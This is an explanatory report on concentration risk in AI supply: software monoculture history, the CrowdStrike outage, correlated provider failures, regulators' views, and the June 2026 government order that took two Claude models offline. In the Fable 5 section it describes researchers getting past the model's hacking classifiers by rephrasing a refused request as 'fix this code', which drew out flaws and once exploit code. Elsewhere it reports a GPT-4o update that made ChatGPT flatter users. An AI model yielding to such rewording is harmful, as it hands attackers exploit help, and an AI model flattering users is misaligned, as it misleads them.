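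The evidence for this is suggestive at best. Meta was releasing open-weight models before DeepSeek became well known, and it had plenty of chips. Chinese developers also used American hardware. Epoch AI cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 100,000 advanced Nvidia chips into China in 2024, and its ownership figures leave out both smuggled chips and computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. The success of these models shows that chip controls have not prevented competition from China, but not how many more competitors there would have been without them.

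Privileges for large cloud providers have probably contributed little to market concentration so far, mainly because the US government never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule, which contained the most generous ones.

### If models become a commodity

*Who Wins AI?* (Gahntz, 2026) describes four possible futures for the AI market, which depend on how interchangeable models become and how much it costs to build a competitive one. In two of them, models become a commodity, meaning that buyers care about the price and not about who made the model.

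In the future that Gahntz calls "Generic AI", training becomes cheap and many companies catch up with the leaders, as drug makers can when a patent expires. Regulators would then lose much of the control that compute gives them, because capable models would no longer need enormous training runs. The risk of having too few developers would largely disappear too. But the models would still run on chips and clouds from a few companies, and Gahntz concludes that these suppliers do well in all four futures.

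In "Brent Crude AI", named after a grade of oil, models are interchangeable but remain very expensive to build, and a few giant companies sell them. Thresholds would probably matter little, since every producer could afford the compliance costs, but export controls could determine which countries had a producer.

In the other two futures, models stay distinct. Either a few giant companies keep the best general models to themselves, or different companies lead in different fields, such as medicine or engineering, helped by data that others lack.

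Today's market looks like a commodity market for simple tasks but not for difficult ones. Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis report in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* that open-weight models cost about 90% less than comparable closed ones. Buyers still spend most of their money on closed models, which suggests that they don't regard the two as interchangeable. *State of AI* (2026), an analysis of OpenRouter's data, found only a weak relation between a model's price and its use, and concluded that closed models attract the more valuable tasks.

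Commodity models would not necessarily bring variety. Buyers who care only about price may all choose the cheapest model that is good enough. Falling prices could also ruin weaker developers. *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (Wheeler, 2026) warns that dominant companies could absorb their rivals after a crash unless regulators act first.

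## What the debate over software monoculture found

Long before foundation models existed, security researchers argued about the monoculture of Microsoft Windows, which ran on nearly every personal computer, and the worms spreading through it. That debate and later outages show how shared software fails in practice and when variety helps.

### The case against Windows

A worm is a program that spreads copies of itself from one computer to another. The Blaster worm began spreading in August 2003 and infected more than 1.4 million Windows systems in less than a month, according to Stamp's *Risks of Monoculture* (2004). The next month, *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) blamed Microsoft's dominance for damage on this scale. Windows made up 94% of consumer operating systems sold in the United States in 2002, so the next consumer computer a worm reached was likely to run Windows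 too.

The seven authors distinguished redundancy from diversification. A hospital with two identical Windows servers can carry on if a disk fails in one, because disks rarely fail together. But a worm that can break into one server can break into both, so the spare would protect against the worm only if it ran a different kind of system.

Microsoft released patches for flaws, but many customers did not install them. The Slammer worm spread through a flaw that Microsoft had patched six months earlier. Home users often did not know how to install patches, and operators of critical systems feared that an untested patch would break something. With a new mandatory patch about every six days, few could keep up. The Nimda worm could use any of five flaws, so a computer with four of them patched was still open to it.

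Geer and colleagues also thought Windows had more flaws than its competitors. They put its code at four to six times the size of a rival system's, assumed that complexity grows with the square of code size, and extrapolated to 15 to 35 times as many flaws without counting them. If this estimate was even roughly right, some of the damage came from Windows being badly built, and better engineering would have reduced it however many people used the system.

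Customers found it hard to leave Microsoft because its Office programs worked best with Windows and everyone else exchanged Office documents. The report therefore called for Microsoft to publish the technical details competitors needed to make compatible products, and to offer equally good versions of Office for other systems. It also proposed that no operating system should run on more than 50% of the computers in a government or a critical industry. It argued that splitting Microsoft into an operating-system company and an applications company would do little good, since that would leave two monopolies.

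The report was controversial. RedMonk's *Monoculture or Mass Hysteria* (2003) pointed out that its publisher, the trade association CCIA, had close links to Microsoft's main competitors. Daniel Geer lost his job as chief technology officer of the consulting firm @Stake, according to eWeek's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006).

### The cost of variety

Dave Aucsmith, then at Microsoft, replied to Geer in *Monoculture* (Geer and Aucsmith, 2003). He argued that companies standardise to save money on buying, running and maintaining computers, and that a company with two systems might have to write its own applications twice. He compared this to airlines, which keep to a few types of aircraft even though a design fault could ground the whole fleet.

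An airline that flies only one type of aircraft bears much of the loss itself if its fleet cannot fly, and its passengers can try another airline unless every airline has chosen the same aircraft. Stamp calls software monoculture a tragedy of the commons because the internet as a whole would be safer with more variety, but each user has good reasons to pick the popular product. In the debate *Is an Operating System Monoculture a Threat to Security?*, Geer (2004) conceded that a remedy would be "neither cheap nor easy".

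Another objection was that attackers target whatever is popular. In InternetNews' *Diversity Not the Answer to Monoculture Computing*, the analyst Gartenberg noted that viruses regularly plagued Macintosh users in the early 1990s, when Apple had a double-digit market share. This is true, but it does little to weaken Geer's argument, because a virus written for the Macintosh generally did not infect Windows computers. A market with several popular systems would therefore suffer more kinds of attack, each with fewer victims.

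Bruce Schneier, who co-wrote the 2003 report, later found three flaws in its argument. First, he observed in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (Schneier, 2010) that computers with the same operating system still differ in their firewalls, antivirus programs and settings. The Storm worm reached between one and ten million machines out of more than a billion possible victims, at most about 1%. Second, he thought that one system locked down by experts was safer than two run by people who knew each less well. Third, two or three alternatives offer very little variety compared with the hundreds of kinds of potato that protect South American farmers.

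The last of these points applies more to attacks than to accidents. An attacker who fails to get into one system can try the other. A faulty update to one system doesn't spread to an unrelated one, so a hospital that has both can usually keep working.

### Which attacks variety stops

Some weaknesses belong to a particular program and others to a standard that every program follows. Stamp gives the example of SYN flooding, where an attacker opens many connections to a server and never completes them, until the server has no room for genuine visitors. The attack abuses the internet's rules for opening a connection. Replacing Windows with another system does not prevent it, because the other system must follow the same rules.

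The US Air Force faced the question in practice in 2007, when it planned to put nearly identical software on all its new desktop computers. Ken Birman and Fred Schneider of Cornell University held a workshop for the Air Force with speakers from industry and universities. Their report, *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (Schneider, 2008), sorts attacks by the mistake that lets the attacker in.

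A configuration attack exploits a badly set up computer, such as one that still has its default password. Using standard machines helps prevent these attacks because experts can prepare one secure setup and copy it everywhere. Participants in the workshop believed that configuration attacks were the most common kind but had no data to confirm it.

A technology attack exploits an error in the software itself, as Blaster did. Standardizing machines makes such attacks worse, because the same attack works on all of them.

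A trust attack starts from one captured computer and moves to others that trust it. Variety among the computers can help the attacker. Suppose ten computers trust each other completely, and an attacker has a 5% chance each year of finding a way into any given type. The yearly chance of a break-in is 5% if all ten are the same type, but $1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 40\%$ if they are ten unrelated types. After breaking into one, the attacker can reach the other nine because they trust it. The solution is to reduce the trust between the computers.

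The workshop advised the Air Force to go ahead with its standard desktop, mainly to defend against configuration attacks. It expected attackers to turn to technology attacks once the easier openings were closed, and recommended another kind of variety as a defence.

### Artificial diversity

Artificial diversity means varying copies of the same program so that they work alike for the user but differently for an attacker. The most common form is randomising the memory layout.

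Blaster used a buffer overflow, in which a program sets aside room for, say, 100 characters, the attacker sends 200, and the extra characters overwrite neighbouring memory. If they overwrite the address of the program's next instruction, the attacker can choose where the program jumps. The attacker has to know where useful code is stored, which is easy when every copy of the program stores it in the same place. With a randomised layout, the operating system picks a new place for it, typically each time the computer or program starts.

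If there are 256 possible places and a worm always guesses the same one, it will take over about 3,900 of every million machines it attacks. On most of the others the program will crash. Schneider's report emphasises this drawback, that the defence turns a theft or a takeover into an outage. That is a good trade for a bank guarding its records but a poor one for an air-traffic controller. The defence also only makes a takeover less likely, and researchers had already defeated several versions of it.

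Microsoft announced in 2006 that Windows Vista would include such scrambling, and Geer told eWeek that he felt "total vindication". He was partly right, because Microsoft had accepted that identical copies were dangerous, but it had found a way to vary them without giving up market share. Birman and Schneider concluded in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (2009) that a monoculture combined with automated diversity was a sensible defence.

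### The CrowdStrike failure

Randomised memory does not help when the supplier itself distributes the fault. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains how an update to Falcon, the company's security program that watches computers for signs of intrusion, crashed millions of Windows computers on 19 July 2024.

1. In February 2024 CrowdStrike gave Falcon a new ability to watch named pipes, channels through which Windows programs exchange data. The definition for the new detection rules had 21 fields, but Falcon's code supplied only 20 values.
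2. The company's tests did not reveal the mismatch. They used a wildcard in the 21st field, which matches anything, so Falcon never tried to read the missing value. The first few sets of rules that customers received did the same.
3. On 19 July CrowdStrike sent out a file with a rule that did check the 21st field. Its validation program assumed that Falcon would supply 21 values, and approved the file.
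4. The next time Windows reported activity on a pipe, Falcon looked for the 21st value, read an invalid part of memory and crashed the computer.
5. The computer restarted, loaded Falcon and the same file, and typically crashed again.

When an ordinary program reads invalid memory, it closes and the rest of the computer keeps running. Part of Falcon ran in the kernel, the core of Windows that controls everything else, where the same mistake stops the whole machine. Security companies run software there so that it can detect every new process and changed file, and block malicious ones. CrowdStrike also loaded Falcon early in start-up to catch malware that starts before ordinary programs, so restarting the computer did not help.

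CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, which protected computers that had not yet received it. Machines that kept crashing rarely stayed on long enough to download the correction, so staff usually had to start each one in a recovery mode and delete the file by hand. It took ten days to get about 99% of the Windows machines running Falcon back online.

Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that CrowdStrike's update affected 8.5 million devices, fewer than 1% of all Windows machines. The disruption spread around the world because the company's customers were mostly large organisations running critical services. A small share of all computers can include a large share of those that check in passengers or display hospital records. Overall market share is therefore a poor measure of this risk, and a 50% cap on each supplier would probably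 not have prevented the outage. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Risks Associated with IT Monoculture Needs Further Examination* notes that there is still no agreed threshold for calling something a monoculture.

Variety in operating systems did protect some computers. CrowdStrike's *Technical Details on Today’s Outage* states that computers running Linux or macOS did not use the faulty file. A company with Falcon on every computer could therefore lose only those running Windows.

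### What a staged rollout would have changed

In a staged rollout, a supplier sends an update to a small group of machines, waits to see whether they keep working and then moves on to larger groups. CrowdStrike did not do this with its detection rules. If it had begun with 1% of the machines that eventually crashed, about 85,000 would have failed. They would have stopped reporting to CrowdStrike within minutes, and the company could have cancelled the rest of the rollout.

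When a security software update is released in stages, the machines that receive it last are unprotected against a new attack until then. An hour's delay would still have done far less harm than the outage, which Geller, a reporter for Cybersecurity Dive, says caused billions of dollars in damage.

Staging a release works only if the fault causes a noticeable problem during the wait between stages. The mismatch between 20 and 21 values was on customers' computers for months without doing any harm. Staging the February version would therefore not have exposed it, but staging the July file would have exposed it almost at once.

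CrowdStrike has since corrected the mismatch, added checks that stop Falcon from reading a value that isn't there, and introduced staged releases for detection rules. Customers can now choose when and where those rules install. A bank can install them on its office computers first and on its payment servers a day later.

Microsoft changed its requirements for other security companies too. *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025) says that companies in Microsoft's partner programme must release updates gradually and monitor the results. Microsoft also announced a way for security products to run outside the kernel, so that a crash in one of them would be much less likely to crash Windows. If most security companies move to this platform, they will depend on a new shared component, and an error in it could affect all their products. That seems a reasonable trade, since many of these products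 already depended on the kernel.

Another tool, quick machine recovery, lets Microsoft send a repair to computers that cannot start. Microsoft's *When threats rise, Windows security matters* explains that the tool is off on the Pro and Enterprise editions of Windows until an administrator enables it. The organisations that suffered most in 2024 therefore get it only if they turn it on.

There is little sign that customers have left CrowdStrike in response. Alspach (2026) reports in *CrowdStrike Is ‘Cybersecurity's Infrastructure Layer’ For AI Era* that the company beat Wall Street's expectations in the quarter to July 2026 and that its chief executive described surging demand. On this evidence, most customers preferred safer updates from CrowdStrike to paying for two suppliers.

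### Seven outages in a week

In November 2026, seven well-known organisations had technical failures within seven days. The table is based on the Associated Press report *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026).

| Date | What failed | Reported cause |
|---|---|---|
| 11 November | Microsoft 365, including email and the Copilot assistant | A server upgrade, and a "latent defect" in an earlier network fix |
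| 13 November | The Federal Aviation Administration's network, grounding US flights for over four hours | A malfunction in that network |
| 16 November | United Airlines' systems | None given |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase payments | A software bug |
| 17 November | Apple's App Store and other services | An internal update |
| 17 November | Sign-ins at Marriott | An unspecified technical issue |
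| 17 November | A classified network at the National Security Agency | Maintenance |

The government and the companies reported no evidence of a cyberattack or of a link between the outages. Microsoft added that AI had not caused its outage.

Chance produces such clusters more often than most people expect. Suppose 200 prominent organisations each have one newsworthy outage a year, at random and independently. They would average just under four outages a week, but about one week in ten would have seven or more. (Both the 200 organisations and the rate of one outage a year are invented, and real outages are not spread evenly over the year.) After the first few outages in a cluster, journalists and the public also pay attention to failures they would normally ignore.

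To show that monoculture caused a group of failures, an investigator has to find the component they share. In July 2024 that was easy, because every crashed computer had the same file. In November the closest thing to a shared component was PHP, a programming language that runs much of the web. AI had recently helped to find serious flaws in it, and organisations were hurrying to install the patches. The director of national intelligence said that some of the National Security Agency's systems had failed to come back online after this patching. PHP can thus cause outages in many places at once even without an attack, because all its users have to make a risky change in the same few weeks. But nobody has connected the other six failures to PHP.

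The Microsoft 365 outage was itself a shared failure, because one company's defect interrupted email and meetings for customers around the world. Microsoft had begun deploying the network fix over the summer. Like the February version of Falcon, the fix contained a defect that stayed hidden for months, until something else changed.

### How far this applies to hosted AI models

Schneider's report did not analyse services that run on central servers. It noted that nobody had yet connected millions of simple machines to a few data centres, so little was known about the risks. Hosted AI now works much like this.

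Customers of a hosted model do not have to install repairs themselves, which largely removes the problem that Slammer exposed. The problem remains for open-weight models, because a hospital that downloaded one last year may still be running the flawed version.

Recovery should usually be easier as well. A provider can restore the previous version of a model from its own data centre, and the hospital's computers will still start. But this does not undo errors the faulty version has already made. If it left an allergy out of a patient's summary, the summary stays wrong until someone corrects it.

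Customers lose most of the accidental variety that limited the Storm worm to 1% of its possible victims, because their requests go to the same model even though their firewalls and settings differ. Randomised memory protects the servers from some attacks but does not vary the model. Extra servers running the same version provide redundancy in Geer's sense, which helps if a machine breaks but not if the model is wrong.

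The warning about trust attacks applies to companies that use AI agents from several developers. If the agents act on each other's messages without checking them, an attacker needs to deceive only the most vulnerable one.

Staged rollout of hosted models works well against faults that stop or slow the service, but it is much less reliable against faults in what the model writes. Suppose a provider's customers send it a million patient records a day, and a new version misreads one record in 10,000. A trial on 1% of the records would produce about one misreading a day. Nothing would crash, so someone at the hospital would have to notice the error and realise that the new version had caused it. The provider would have a better chance of finding the fault if it ran both versions on the same records before release and had people examine any answers that differed.

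## How a shared provider fails for all its users at once

As in the example of three institutions on one system, sharing a provider makes customers' failures coincide, but each customer fails no more often than it would with a separate, equally reliable provider. The number of customers that fail together depends on how closely their failures are correlated.

### The arithmetic of failing together

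Suppose $n$ customers each lose their AI service on a fraction $p$ of days. On an average day $np$ of them are without it, whether or not they share a provider. The spread around that average depends on $r$, the correlation between any two customers' failures, which is 0 if they fail independently and 1 if they always fail together:

$$\text{variance} = n\,p(1-p)\,[1+(n-1)r]$$

If 100 hospitals each lose service on 1% of days, an average of one is down per day, whatever the correlation $r$ between any two hospitals' outages. The variance of the number down each day is about 1 if $r = 0$, about 50 if $r = 0.5$ and 99 if $r = 1$. When $r = 1$, all 100 hospitals lose service on the same 1% of days.

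If the region keeps ten emergency teams to help hospitals work on paper, independent failures will almost never occupy all ten. If the hospitals share one provider, its failure leaves 90 of them without help on one day in a hundred.

A planner needs to know how failures cluster as well as their variance. A correlation of 0.09 could mean that the hospitals fall into ten groups of ten, each failing as a unit, so that a group fails on about one day in ten. It could also mean that all 100 fail together about once in three years and otherwise fail independently. Ten teams are usually enough for the group failures but far too few when all 100 hospitals fail at once.

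Engineers speak of common-cause failure when one fault disables several systems that were supposed to back each other up. Suppose a hospital buys two AI services, each of which is down 1% of the time. If they fail independently, both are down $0.01 \times 0.01 = 0.01\%$ of the time, or about 53 minutes a year. Now suppose half of each service's failures come from a cloud that both use. The cloud takes out both services 0.5% of the time, and each fails on its own for roughly another 0.5%:

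$$0.005 + 0.005 \times 0.005 \approx 0.5\%$$

Both are then down for about 44 hours a year, fifty times as long. A third service on the same cloud would barely help, because it would stop along with the other two.

### Six routes to a shared failure

| Route | What happens to customers | Usual warning |
|---|---|---|
| Outage | The service stops or slows down | None |
| Faulty model update | The service keeps running but its answers get worse | None, and customers may not notice at first |
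| Shared vulnerability | An attack that works on one customer's application works on many others | Sometimes a public notice |
| Price or policy change | Customers must pay more, change their software or give up a use | Usually weeks or months |
| Insolvency | The service closes or passes to a new owner | Often months of visible losses |
| Legal order | The provider has to withdraw a model, as Anthropic did with two in June 2026 | Hours to months |

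Policy changes can come without notice too. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed older models from ChatGPT the same day, then brought GPT-4o back for paying users after complaints. Businesses that used the older models through OpenAI's API kept access to them.

Insolvency could spread from one provider to another. In the foreword to its *Financial Stability Review* (2026), the European Central Bank warns that AI companies are taking on more debt, and that circular financing, as when a cloud provider invests in a developer that rents its machines, makes it hard to judge the real demand for their products. If a model developer went bankrupt, a cloud provider that had invested in it would lose money on its investment as well as the orders it had counted on, and might have less to spend on data centres for its other customers.

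### Outages

Amazon's outage of 20 October 2025 began in northern Virginia when DynamoDB, a widely used database, lost all its addresses in DNS, the internet's address book. Programs find an online service by looking up its name in DNS, and Amazon uses automatic programs to keep its entries current. One of these ran unusually slowly and wrote an old set of addresses for DynamoDB over a newer one. A second was clearing out old sets at that moment and deleted the one that had just gone live. The automatic programs could not repair the empty entry.

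Engineers restored DynamoDB's address in under three hours, but full recovery took about fifteen. Amazon's system for starting new virtual machines also depended on the database, and by the time DynamoDB came back, that system had so much work waiting that it kept timing out.

The outage affected Snapchat, the messaging app Signal, Lloyds Bank in Britain and the AI search company Perplexity. Perplexity's case is the most instructive for monoculture because the company offered models from several developers but could still go down without any of those models failing.

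Cloud providers try to contain such faults by dividing each region into zones with separate buildings and power supplies. This protects against a fire or a power cut, but not against a fault in software that all the zones use. War can also defeat this separation. In March 2026, drones struck two Amazon facilities in the United Arab Emirates, and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain.

In June 2025, a routine operating-system update cut many of OpenAI's GPU servers off from the network, and at the worst point roughly a third of ChatGPT requests failed. Most requests still got through, so the correlation between failures for customers of one provider can be well below 1.

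### Faulty updates

An update to GPT-4o in April 2025 made ChatGPT flatter its users and endorse bad ideas. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later, when about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. A small group of users had tried the update first and seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the measurements. A staged release offers little protection when the fault improves the scores the provider uses to judge the update.

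A provider can also degrade a model without changing it. In August and early September 2025, three bugs in Anthropic's servers made some of Claude's answers worse. One sent ordinary requests to servers set up for very long documents. It affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, but 16% in the worst hour after a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across its servers. Another bug occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. Anthropic's tests missed the problems partly because Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes.

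Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip, and the bugs affected them differently. Customers who used Claude through Amazon's cloud did not see the stray characters. Using different hardware thus protected some users of the same model, but it also made the bugs harder to find because customers' complaints did not match.

In April 2026 Anthropic traced several weeks of complaints about its coding agent, Claude Code, to three changes in the software around the model. One was a bug that kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning. Developers who called the model directly were not affected. A company that builds its own software on a provider's model avoids some faulty updates but has to maintain that software itself.

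### Suppliers that customers cannot see

On 18 November 2025, many people could reach neither ChatGPT nor Claude for about three hours, although both companies' models were working. Both companies used Cloudflare, which handles traffic between websites and their visitors to speed it up and block attacks. A change to one of Cloudflare's databases had doubled the size of a file used by its bot filter. The file exceeded a fixed limit, which crashed the software that routes traffic. A business that paid for both assistants so that one could replace the other lost access to both during the outage.

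A shared supplier's failure can also affect websites that have never bought anything from it. Google's cloud failed on 12 June 2025 after a policy entry with blank fields crashed a program that checks customers' requests. One of Cloudflare's storage services relied partly on Google and failed too, so websites that used Cloudflare could lose features.

The arithmetic above for two services also applies to two model providers that rent from the same cloud. A shared chip supplier is usually a less urgent risk, because chips already in a data centre keep working if the factory stops. But a stoppage would delay new capacity for everyone, and a defect in the supplier's drivers could affect several providers at about the same time.

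A hospital looking for a real backup has to ask which cloud, region, login service and network each provider uses, and the answers may change when a provider signs a new hosting contract.

### Overload

A failure can also spread between providers that share nothing, because customers of the failed service move to the others. Suppose three providers normally handle 40, 30 and 30 units of demand, and each can serve 20% more than usual. If the largest fails and all its customers move, the other two receive 100 units of demand but can serve only 72. They would need 67% spare capacity to serve everyone. Few providers are likely to keep that much in reserve, because idle AI chips are expensive.

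Providers that are still running can turn away users arriving from the one that failed, which protects their existing customers but leaves the new arrivals without service. If they try to serve everyone, responses may slow until requests time out and programs resend them, which adds more load. ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity all had outages on 4 June 2024. The news site TechCrunch suggested that ChatGPT's users might have overwhelmed the other two, but nobody has confirmed this.

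The evidence of overload during recovery is firmer. When Google restarted its failed program in June 2025, so many copies in its large Iowa region requested data at once that they overloaded the database they relied on. That region took nearly three hours to recover, longer than most others. Google's engineers have since had to make each copy wait a random interval before retrying.

### What financial regulators know

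Banks report serious technical failures to their supervisors, so finance should offer better evidence about shared providers than most industries do. Regulators have described the risks in some detail but measured few of them.

In the ECB's *The rise of artificial intelligence*, Leitner, Singh and colleagues (2024) warned that if financial firms used AI widely and bought it from few suppliers, operational risk could rise and some suppliers could become too big to fail, so governments would feel forced to rescue them. They also warned that AI could make firms trade alike, which might happen even without an outage.

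The ECB returned to the subject on 18 November 2026 with Weistroffer's *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry and the real economy* (2026). Banks and asset managers use AI for credit scoring, fraud detection and portfolio management. According to EconoTimes' summary of the research, *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026), the same technology can expose them to common risks even when they use it for different tasks. The summary also describes an indirect channel, through the companies that banks lend to and funds invest in. For example, a bank with its own servers could still lose money if AI disrupted its borrowers' businesses.

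Eurostat found that about a fifth of EU businesses used some form of AI in 2025, roughly 6.5 percentage points more than a year earlier. American surveys show more use in finance than in manufacturing, but the ECB cautions that the surveys' questions and definitions differ too much for direct comparison. Anthropic's data show that people delegated whole tasks to Claude in 39% of task-oriented conversations on its website in August 2025, up from 27% in January. These figures indicate that AI use is growing, but they don't measure how many banks would stop working if a particular provider did. The ECB asks for better data.

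The ECB's companion study, Wendelborn's *Decoding the cyber-AI nexus* (2026), provides figures on actual incidents. About one in five cyber incidents at euro area banks began with an outside supplier, according to EconoTimes' *ECB Warns Cyber Incidents at Tech Providers Could Hit Euro Area Banks* (2026). Malicious acts caused only a small share of major incidents. Most major incidents had limited effects, and none has yet threatened the euro area banking system as a whole. The ECB took its data on causes from reports that banks must file under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, covering early 2025 to the third quarter of 2026.

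The one-in-five figure is a share of incidents, so it doesn't measure how often banks failed together. Fifty reports of supplier failures could come from fifty small events at different banks or from one event at a supplier that all fifty banks used. Supervisors could begin to estimate $r$ by grouping the reports by date and supplier. The same law requires financial firms to keep registers of their technology contracts, which would help.

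The gaps are larger worldwide. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which the G20 created after the 2008 crisis to monitor cross-border risks, reported in October 2025 that authorities were at an "early stage" in tracking AI risks. Insurance Journal's *AI’s Growth Leaves Financial Regulators Struggling to Catch Up* (2025) quotes the FSB's view that dependence on outside suppliers is among the hardest risks to monitor, because data are scarce and suppliers are not transparent. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *FSB issues fourth AI report* (2025), the board drew on a survey of its members, interviews, public information and outreach.

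The FSB's *Monitoring adoption of artificial intelligence and related vulnerabilities in the financial sector* (2025) considered criticality, concentration and substitutability in a case study of the AI supply chain. Suppose 80% of banks use one provider to draft marketing emails, and 20% use another to approve payments. The first market is more concentrated, but the second provider's failure would do more harm, especially if the banks could not replace it. A regulator who looked only at market shares would focus on the wrong company. The report also noted that competition in hardware had grown since 2024, while global technology companies had gained control of more parts of the supply chain.

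The board's tone was more urgent by August 2026, when its chair, Andrew Bailey, asked firms to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms or shared technology dependencies" (Martin, 2026, *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*). In October the board published twelve recommended practices for financial firms. The last covers outside AI suppliers, including supply-chain concentration and business continuity plans, according to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026). The practices are voluntary, and although they may help a bank prepare for its own supplier's failure, the bank has little reason to pay to protect the rest of the system.

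### When the large provider is more reliable

The arithmetic so far assumes that large and small providers fail equally often, but they may not. The ECB acknowledges that outsourcing can make banks more resilient. Large providers may get early access to the most advanced AI models and have the experts to use them to defend their own systems and their clients'. They can also afford engineers on call at all hours and spare data centres.

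Suppose a large provider is down 0.1% of the time and each small one 1%. A hospital with no backup should choose the large provider, which cuts its downtime by nine-tenths. If 100 hospitals all do the same, patients face far less downtime in total, but 0.1% of the time every hospital loses service at once.

Two neighbouring hospitals might send patients to each other in an emergency. If they use separate small providers that fail independently, both hospitals are down at once 0.01% of the time. If they share the large provider, both are down 0.1% of the time, ten times as long. To match the two small providers, the large one would need a hundredth of the downtime of each.

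That advantage depends on the small providers failing independently. If half of their failures came from a cloud they shared, both hospitals would be down at once about 0.5% of the time, and the large provider would be better for each hospital and for the pair. Small AI companies often rent from the same few clouds, so this is a realistic possibility. Public status pages are not enough to determine how much providers differ in reliability, because each company decides what to report as an incident.

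## The June 2026 order that took two Claude models offline

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic in a letter to stop foreign nationals from using two leading AI models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both for every customer worldwide that evening. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and access began to return the next day. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, this was the first time a government intervention had suspended general access to a model.

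### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released both models on 9 June. They share the same underlying model but have different safeguards, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains. Fable 5, the public version, came with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block requests related to hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners that use it to defend software against attack.

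Researchers at Amazon soon found a way around Fable's safeguards. Elly Rostoum of CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, writes that the researchers gave Fable code with known and deliberately planted flaws and asked it to look for security problems. Fable refused, but when they then asked it to "fix this code", it identified several flaws. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

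Amazon raised its concerns with the government, even though it has invested in Anthropic and rents it computing capacity. Amazon also sells competing models, so it had interests on both sides.

The government and Anthropic disagree about what happened next. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports a claim by David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. Anthropic says it received a 90-minute ultimatum and no technical details, according to CEPA. Both accounts could be largely true, since a company with 90 minutes and no details might well refuse.

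The letter arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time on a Friday, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The software developer Simon Willison (2026) ran a script that sent Fable a greeting about once a minute to see when it would stop answering. Fable first failed to answer at 9:59 pm, less than five hours after the letter arrived.

### Why everyone lost access

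The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before providing either model to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the term covers everyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful resident of the United States, and organisations incorporated elsewhere. The requirement also covered access by some of Anthropic's employees.

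The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic said it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. It could have blocked foreign internet addresses, but those only indicate a user's location. Business accounts made the problem harder because a bank in Ohio, for example, might send questions from thousands of employees through one account without identifying them to Anthropic. The know-your-customer checks once planned for cloud providers would not have solved this either, because they identify a company and its owners, not its staff.

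A rough check for foreign nationals would have been risky. The letter threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties", according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic said it had deployed Fable to hundreds of millions of people. If 100 million of them were foreign nationals (an invented figure) and the check caught 99%, a million would still have had access.

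### The legal authority

The department used an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a licence for certain exports. Such a letter takes effect without public consultation. The government had used these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter:

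- **Military intelligence.** Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets the department require a licence when an item might reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.
- **Emerging technology.** The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before.

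The first ground concerns particular countries, but the letter covered the whole world, including close allies such as Britain and Canada. It is also unclear whether using a model counts as an export. A user sends a question and receives an answer, while the model's parameters stay on the provider's servers. The department had long treated remote use of software, like rented computing power, as outside export law.

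The Harvard Law Review essay considers a possible reply that access to a model gives away some of its technology, because a competitor can train its own model on a huge number of the first model's answers, a process called distillation. The essay finds this argument weak because giving a finished program to a foreign national in the United States does not count as an export under the rules, even though an engineer could laboriously reconstruct how the program works. Rozenshtein suggests that an individual answer might count as controlled technology if it contained information needed to build a cyberweapon. That would justify blocking dangerous answers. To justify banning all foreign use, the government would also have to show that Anthropic's filters did not work, a point on which the two sides disagreed.

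Members of Congress and a customer challenged the department's letter within two weeks. On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked the department for its evidence and asked whether it had tested competing models against the same standard (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Legion LegalTech, a Fable customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. The department withdrew the controls a week later, which probably left the company with much less to sue over.

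At a House hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, said the letter had not needed the review by other departments that licence applications go through. S&P Global (2026) reports that he also said companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary process in Executive Order 14409. His remark supports critics who call the arrangement de facto licensing.

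### How access returned

Mythos 5 came back first, although it had fewer safeguards. On 26 June the department allowed its return to more than 100 listed American companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). The department also exempted their foreign employees, so the organisations did not have to check anyone's nationality. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

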